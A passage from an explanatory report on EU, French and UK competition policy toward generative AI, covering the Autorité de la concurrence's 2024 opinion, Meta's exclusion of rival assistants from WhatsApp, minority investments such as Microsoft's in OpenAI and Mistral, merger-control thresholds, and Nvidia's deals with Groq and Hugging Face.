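Contributors to the consultation raised no particular concern about restrictions of this kind, though some said that large companies find it easier to attract talent. The Autorité acknowledged this in its passage on staff, where it called only for vigilance and made no finding about such restrictions.

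The warning looks more relevant since Nvidia's deal with Groq, one of the new chip companies the Autorité listed in 2024. In December 2025 Nvidia announced a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired several Groq executives, including the founder, Jonathan Ross. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) puts the deal at $17 billion. Soon afterwards, the US Justice Department began investigating whether Nvidia had structured the deal to avoid antitrust review, and it has sent the company a formal request for information. The department could seek a fine but is unlikely to try to undo the deal.

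That case may be difficult to prove. As Stanciuc (2026) explains in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, merger law mainly concerns who controls a company, and Nvidia did not gain control of Groq by taking a non-exclusive licence. Groq still exists and can license its technology to others, but it may be unable to compete as it did before. The exclusion theory the Autorité outlined would address that loss of a competitor more directly, because it does not depend on who controls Groq.

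### Why users matter

Users bring in revenue, and their feedback, such as ratings and rephrased questions, helps the developer refine its next model. The Autorité thought this feedback loop could quickly consolidate a developer's strong position.

The opinion did not measure the effect of user feedback, and later events suggest that this effect has limits. OpenAI had a long head start in collecting feedback after it launched ChatGPT in 2022, yet Google and Anthropic were also among the three market leaders by May 2026. Feedback may still protect all three from smaller competitors.

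Large technology companies can also bring AI to users they already have. Tying means selling one product only together with another, and becomes a competition problem when the company is dominant in the first product. Self-preferencing means that a company favours its own service over rivals that depend on its platform. The Autorité gave several examples of integration that might raise such problems:

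- Microsoft had built its Copilot assistant into Word, Excel and the rest of Microsoft 365.
- Google had put AI-written answers, called AI Overview, into its search engine, so that users no longer had to visit the source sites.
- Google had made its Gemini app available on more Android phones and had agreed to supply AI to Samsung's.

These examples differ in how much choice they leave users. In 2024 businesses paid extra for Copilot in Microsoft 365 and could decline it. Google users see an AI Overview when they search, without asking for one. Phone owners can install ChatGPT alongside Gemini, but many will use whichever assistant is already installed. Integration can also be useful, since an assistant inside Word can work on the open document. An authority would have to show that integration shuts out competitors and that its benefits do not outweigh the harm.

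### Meta's AI in WhatsApp

The main European test so far concerns Meta, which was not among the Autorité's examples. Until January 2026, people could use ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke inside WhatsApp (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*). Meta changed its terms in October 2025 to exclude them, which left only its own Meta AI. This is closer to self-preferencing than to tying, because Meta is accused of shutting rivals out.

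The Commission opened an investigation in December 2025. In March 2026 Meta readmitted rival AI assistants to WhatsApp for a fee, but the Commission considered this equivalent to the ban, according to Houthoff's *A rare show of force* (2026). On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access until the investigation ends (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The order can last until June 2029. PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* notes that the Commission had ordered interim measures only once before under its current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019.

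Meta said it would appeal, objecting that the Commission was letting OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it, as Chan (2026) reported in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*. The objection has some force for ChatGPT, which has its own app and a huge audience, but less for a start-up like Luzia, which has more to lose if it cannot reach people in the messaging apps they already use. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified the ban.

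The Commission acted about six months after opening the case, the kind of speed the Autorité had asked for. But an interim order requires only a finding that the conduct infringes the rules "at first sight". The Commission still has to decide whether Meta abused a dominant position.

Italy's competition authority has examined tying more directly. In July 2025 it opened an investigation into Meta for adding Meta AI to WhatsApp without users asking for it. It later extended the case to Meta's ban on rivals, and in December 2025 ordered Meta to suspend the ban in Italy. The tying complaint is harder to assess than the ban because WhatsApp users can ignore Meta AI and open another app, so the assessment depends largely on how many do.

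## Investments in AI start-ups and how European authorities treated them

Much of the money that model developers spend on chips, data and staff comes from companies that sell them chips or computing. Microsoft invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google both invested in Anthropic. The Autorité de la concurrence examined such deals in its opinion, starting at paragraph 290. Most are minority investments, in which the investor buys less than half of the company. Authorities rarely review them in advance, because the investor usually doesn't gain control in the legal sense.

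### How a minority stake can help or harm competition

The Autorité called these investments "not problematic per se" and even essential to the sector. A start-up gets money and technology that few other investors could offer, and the investor gets access to new technology. But the Autorité also identified several ways a deal could weaken competition. These concerns are based more on economic reasoning and contributors' worries than on documented harm, partly because authorities often don't know the terms of the agreements.

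A company has less reason to compete with a rival if it shares in that rival's profits. In a hypothetical case, an investor owns 20% of a rival and earns $100 in profit on each customer. If 60% of the customers it loses go to the rival, which earns the same profit on each, the investor gets back $12 per lost customer on average (20% × 60% × $100). Losing a customer then costs it $88 instead of $100, so it has slightly less reason to keep its prices low. The investor might also stop developing its own model and use the rival's, which would remove a competitor.

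An investor that is also a customer has a reason to buy from the developer it partly owns. If Microsoft uses OpenAI's models throughout its office software, other developers lose a very large buyer, even if their models are better. When an exclusive agreement limits a popular model to one cloud, businesses that want the model have to use that cloud, and the developer can't seek better terms by making cloud providers compete.

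Partnerships can also give the investor access to the start-up's confidential information, such as its business plans, prices or methods for cleaning data. One contributor worried that a cloud provider could also learn about the start-up's customers, including their prompts and product plans, when some of those customers compete with the provider.

The Autorité thought the risk of coordination was greater when one company invested in several rivals, as Microsoft did with OpenAI and Mistral AI, or when several large companies invested in the same developer, as Amazon and Google did with Anthropic. But having several backers can make a developer more independent. In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to buy computing capacity on Microsoft's Azure. Anthropic can now choose among Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, though all three companies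 have a financial interest in its success.

### Why merger control usually misses these deals

Under EU and French merger control, companies need advance approval for a deal only if the buyer gains control and the companies' turnover exceeds certain thresholds. Control means a lasting ability to exercise "decisive influence" over the other company's strategy. The main EU thresholds are combined worldwide turnover above €5 billion and EU turnover above €250 million for each of at least two of the companies. In 2024, the French thresholds were €150 million worldwide for the companies together and €50 million in France for each of at least two of them. A young model developer can be worth billions of euros and still have too little turnover to meet the individual thresholds.

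A company can gain control without a majority. It may have a veto over strategic decisions or the right to appoint managers, or be the only shareholder active in the industry while the others are financial investors. The Autorité suggested that authorities also look at exclusive cloud and distribution contracts. In a 1991 case, its predecessor found that Gillette had decisive influence over the owner of the Wilkinson razor brand without holding any voting rights. Gillette held convertible bonds, which are loans that can turn into shares, and had agreements that let it influence Wilkinson's commercial policy. A company that fails to notify a merger in France when required can be fined up to 5% of its revenue.

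An authority can also examine a minority stake while reviewing another merger. When the French laboratory group Inovie bought Bio Pôle Antilles in 2022, it also planned to take a stake in the target's only private competitor in Guadeloupe and Saint-Martin. The stake would not have given Inovie control, but the Autorité still included it in the analysis. Inovie promised not to buy into the competitor for ten years. An authority can examine a stake this way only if the investor is also making a larger acquisition in the same market.

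### What an authority can do afterwards

If merger control does not apply, an authority can still investigate a deal under the rules on anticompetitive agreements or abuse of a dominant position. The EU's Court of Justice accepted this in a 1987 case about Philip Morris's stake in its competitor Rothmans. The court held that buying a stake in a competitor is not in itself anticompetitive, but that the buyer may use it to influence the competitor's conduct. It said authorities should consider whether the deal includes commercial cooperation or lets the buyer take control later. The court nevertheless rejected the challenge to the Philip Morris deal.

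The Autorité also raised the possibility of collective dominance, in which several companies are linked closely enough to act as one on the market. Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic could in theory be such a link. An authority would first have to show that the two companies follow a common policy, which is hard to argue because they compete for cloud customers. It would then have to show that they abused their joint position.

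The court's *Towercast* judgment of March 2023 lets national authorities treat a dominant company's full acquisition of another company as an abuse when the deal falls below the thresholds. The Autorité first used the judgment to impose a fine in November 2025, against the medical booking platform Doctolib. Of the €4.665 million total, only €50,000 was for buying Doctolib's main rival, MonDocteur, in 2018. The decision came seven years after the purchase and did little to restore MonDocteur as a competitor.

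### The proposal to disclose more stakes

Article 14 of the DMA requires gatekeepers to tell the European Commission about planned mergers involving digital services, even when turnover is too low for a normal review. This requirement covers purchases of AI developers, although the DMA does not list generative AI as a separate service. The Commission passes the information to national authorities but cannot block a merger under Article 14.

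The Autorité proposed adding a question to the form gatekeepers use to report mergers, about their minority stakes in the same sector as the target. If Microsoft bought a model developer, for example, it would have to list its stakes in OpenAI and Mistral AI. The Commission could make this change without new legislation.

The proposal is modest and leaves out the most common case, a gatekeeper that buys only minority stakes, because such a gatekeeper never has to file the form. Companies that are not gatekeepers, such as Nvidia and OpenAI, would not have to report anything either. The largest AI partnerships are already public, but authorities don't know their terms, such as exclusivity, access to information and rights over the technology.

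The Autorité therefore mentioned a stricter option that would require amending the DMA. Gatekeepers would have to report minority investments in their own right, perhaps using criteria the Commission had suggested for merger control in 2014 and later shelved. Those criteria covered stakes of about 20% or more in a competitor, supplier or customer, and stakes of 5% or more if the investor also had, for instance, a board seat or access to sensitive information. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, so it would have had to report. The Autorité also suggested asking about exclusivity agreements, and this information would probably be more useful than the size of the stake.

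### Microsoft and Mistral AI

Microsoft and Mistral AI announced their partnership in February 2024. Microsoft invested €15 million through a convertible bond and offered Mistral's models in the Azure catalogue. It also gave Mistral access to Azure's supercomputing infrastructure, Mobile World Live reported. The bond was to convert into shares at the next funding round, according to Silicon UK's *UK Regulator Declines To Investigate Microsoft’s Mistral AI Deal*. That round, in June 2024, valued Mistral at about €5.8 billion, so €15 million would buy about 0.26% of the company.

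A stake this small has almost no effect on Microsoft's incentives. Under the earlier formula, Microsoft would recover 26 cents of each $100 of lost profit even if every customer it lost went to Mistral. Any influence would have to come from the computing and distribution agreements, as it partly did in the Gillette case.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined that possibility. It can review a deal that gives the buyer "material influence", a lower threshold than the EU's "decisive influence". MLex's *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers* sets out why the CMA found no material influence. Microsoft would hold less than 1% of Mistral, with no special rights or board seat. Mistral could offer its models on other platforms, and Azure would supply only part of the computing Mistral expected to use. The CMA had been collecting comments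 since 24 April. Its *Microsoft / Mistral AI partnership merger inquiry* (2024) dates the formal launch to 16 May, and the CMA closed the case the next day.

If Microsoft did not have material influence over Mistral, it is very unlikely to have had the decisive influence that EU and French law require. A case about abuse or an anticompetitive agreement would also be weak, because Mistral was free to work with other cloud providers. The remaining concern is that Microsoft, as the host, may be able to see how much businesses use Mistral's models while it also sells OpenAI's. A rule on disclosing stakes would not help, because Microsoft would have that information even if it owned no shares.

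The CMA reached its decision on Mistral in May, six weeks before the Autorité adopted its opinion. The opinion still uses Microsoft's investments in OpenAI and Mistral as an example of the risk of coordination. Its paragraph on foreign investigations mentions the CMA's April request for comments but not the May decision.

Mistral has since received much larger investments. In September 2025 the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML invested €1.3 billion for about 11% of the shares, in a round that valued Mistral at €11.7 billion. Nvidia is also a shareholder. Microsoft's stake will have shrunk as Mistral issued new shares, unless Microsoft bought more.

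### What the other European reviews found

The law firm Linklaters counted five CMA inquiries into AI partnerships. The German competition authority (the Bundeskartellamt) and the European Commission looked at some of the same deals.

| Date | Authority | Deal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Germany | Microsoft and OpenAI | A merger under German law, but OpenAI had too little activity in Germany |
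| 17 May 2024 | UK | Microsoft and Mistral AI | No material influence |
| Summer 2024 | EU | Microsoft and OpenAI | No control |
| 4 September 2024 | UK | Microsoft and Inflection | A merger, cleared because it did not threaten competition |
| September 2024 | EU | Microsoft and Inflection | No review after seven countries withdrew their requests |
| 27 September 2024 | UK | Amazon and Anthropic | Tests for turnover and market share not met |
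| 19 November 2024 | UK | Google and Anthropic | No material influence |
| 29 November 2024 | Germany | Microsoft and Inflection | A merger under German law, but Inflection had too little activity in Germany |
| 5 March 2025 | UK | Microsoft and OpenAI | No change of control that the CMA could review |

No authority blocked a deal or attached conditions to one. Most cases ended before the authority assessed whether the deal harmed competition. The CMA made that assessment only for Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff, and found that Inflection had not been a strong competitor.

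European authorities reached different conclusions about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI because their legal tests differed. German law covers "competitively significant influence", which the Bundeskartellamt found Microsoft had. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gone on to gain control. The Commission applied the strictest test and found no control.

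The evidence on whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI was mixed. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Microsoft offered him a job and was closely involved in the events that led to his return, although it had no formal vote. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of OpenAI at the time, "We are below them, above them, around them." But OpenAI later gained more freedom to buy computing elsewhere, which counted against control. The CMA took 15 months to reach its decision, as Macfarlanes' *Open and shut* notes, and the partnership changed during that time.

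### The Illumina ruling and call-in powers

Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation lets member states ask the Commission to review a merger that falls below the EU thresholds. In 2021 the Commission began encouraging these requests even from countries that could not review the merger under their own law. The Autorité made the first such request, about the US company Illumina's purchase of Grail, which developed cancer tests and had no sales in Europe. The Commission banned the deal in 2022.

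On 3 September 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had no power to accept those requests. Under the ruling, a country with its own merger rules can refer a deal to the Commission only if those rules cover the deal. The French authority's opinion had mentioned the risk that the court might rule this way, because an adviser to the court had recommended the same result in March.

Because of the ruling, the seven countries that had asked the Commission to review Microsoft's deal with Inflection withdrew their requests within weeks. Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's vice-president in charge of competition, said in *Speech by EVP Margrethe Vestager at the webinar on generative AI* (2024) that the episode still showed that such a deal could count as a merger.

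Countries can still refer a deal to the Commission if their law gives them another way to review it. Germany and Austria have thresholds based on the price of the deal. Italy and several others have call-in powers, which let the authority demand notification of mergers below the normal thresholds. Italy used its power in 2024 to refer Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software distributes work among GPUs. The Commission cleared the purchase that December, and Nvidia challenged the referral in court.

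France had no such power when the court ruled. The Autorité consulted on several options in January 2025 and in April backed a call-in power, which requires legislation. Companies object that they can't know in advance whether a small deal will be reviewed. A short deadline for calling in a deal would reduce that uncertainty.

Call-in powers let authorities review deals below the turnover thresholds, but normally only if the buyer gains control, so minority investments can still escape review. France could have called in a purchase of all of Mistral, but not Microsoft's stake of less than 1%.

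### Did the opinion influence other authorities?

European authorities had begun scrutinising both the AI sector and its partnerships before the opinion. The Autorité cited the German review of the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI, and the CMA's December 2023 request for comments on it, as evidence that others shared its concerns, so at first other authorities influenced the French one.

The Commission published a policy brief on competition in generative AI on 19 September 2024, less than three months after the French opinion. Eleven days later, Vestager spoke at the Autorité's event on the subject. She said the brief summarised the Commission's call for contributions, a workshop in June and its market investigations. The Commission had opened that call before the French inquiry began. In the prepared text of her speech, she thanked the Autorité for the invitation but did not mention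 its opinion.

The two authorities agreed on a good deal. Vestager considered partnerships "in principle" good for competition but warned about exclusivity, much as the Autorité had. She also listed "predatory hiring of talent" among the risks, which is close to the French theory about team hiring. This is the part of the speech most likely to reflect French influence, but the Commission had just spent months on Inflection and could easily have reached the same idea by itself.

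The G7 competition authorities met in Rome on 3 and 4 October 2024 and adopted a joint communiqué on AI. They discussed control of key inputs and partnerships between large companies and start-ups, according to the Autorité de la concurrence (2024). The Autorité's president, Benoît Cœuré, took part, so the French view was heard, but Italy chaired the meeting. A working document published there summarised talks the authorities had held throughout the year.

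French influence is easier to see in the Paris summit of December 2026, which the Autorité de la concurrence co-hosted and which, like the opinion, started from key inputs into AI. However, a host has a large say in a summit's agenda and can choose a subject without persuading others to adopt a remedy. When the G7 digital ministers described the summit in advance, they did not include investment in their examples of inputs.

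A change to the Article 14 form would be much stronger evidence, because the proposal was so specific. The Autorité again called for vigilance over such investments in July 2026, which suggests that it did not consider the problem solved.

### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Nvidia's agreement to buy the model-sharing platform Hugging Face raises several of these problems at once. Nvidia already held a stake from a $235 million funding round in August 2023, in which Google, Amazon and Nvidia's competitors AMD and Intel also invested.

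That funding round gave no single chipmaker control of Hugging Face, but a full purchase would. Developers use Hugging Face's software to run models on many kinds of chip. If Nvidia owned the company, it could give its own chips better support or learn early which rival chips were gaining users. But anyone can copy most open models to another site. Nvidia also profits when more people run open models, so it has a reason to keep the platform popular.

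Because Nvidia would gain control, a European review depends mainly on turnover, which may be low for a platform that offers so much for free. If the deal falls below the EU and national thresholds, a country with call-in powers could refer it to the Commission, as Italy did with Run:ai. Nvidia would not have to inform the Commission of the deal under Article 14, because it is not a gatekeeper. For the same reason, the disclosure the Autorité proposed in 2024 would not have covered Nvidia's earlier stake.
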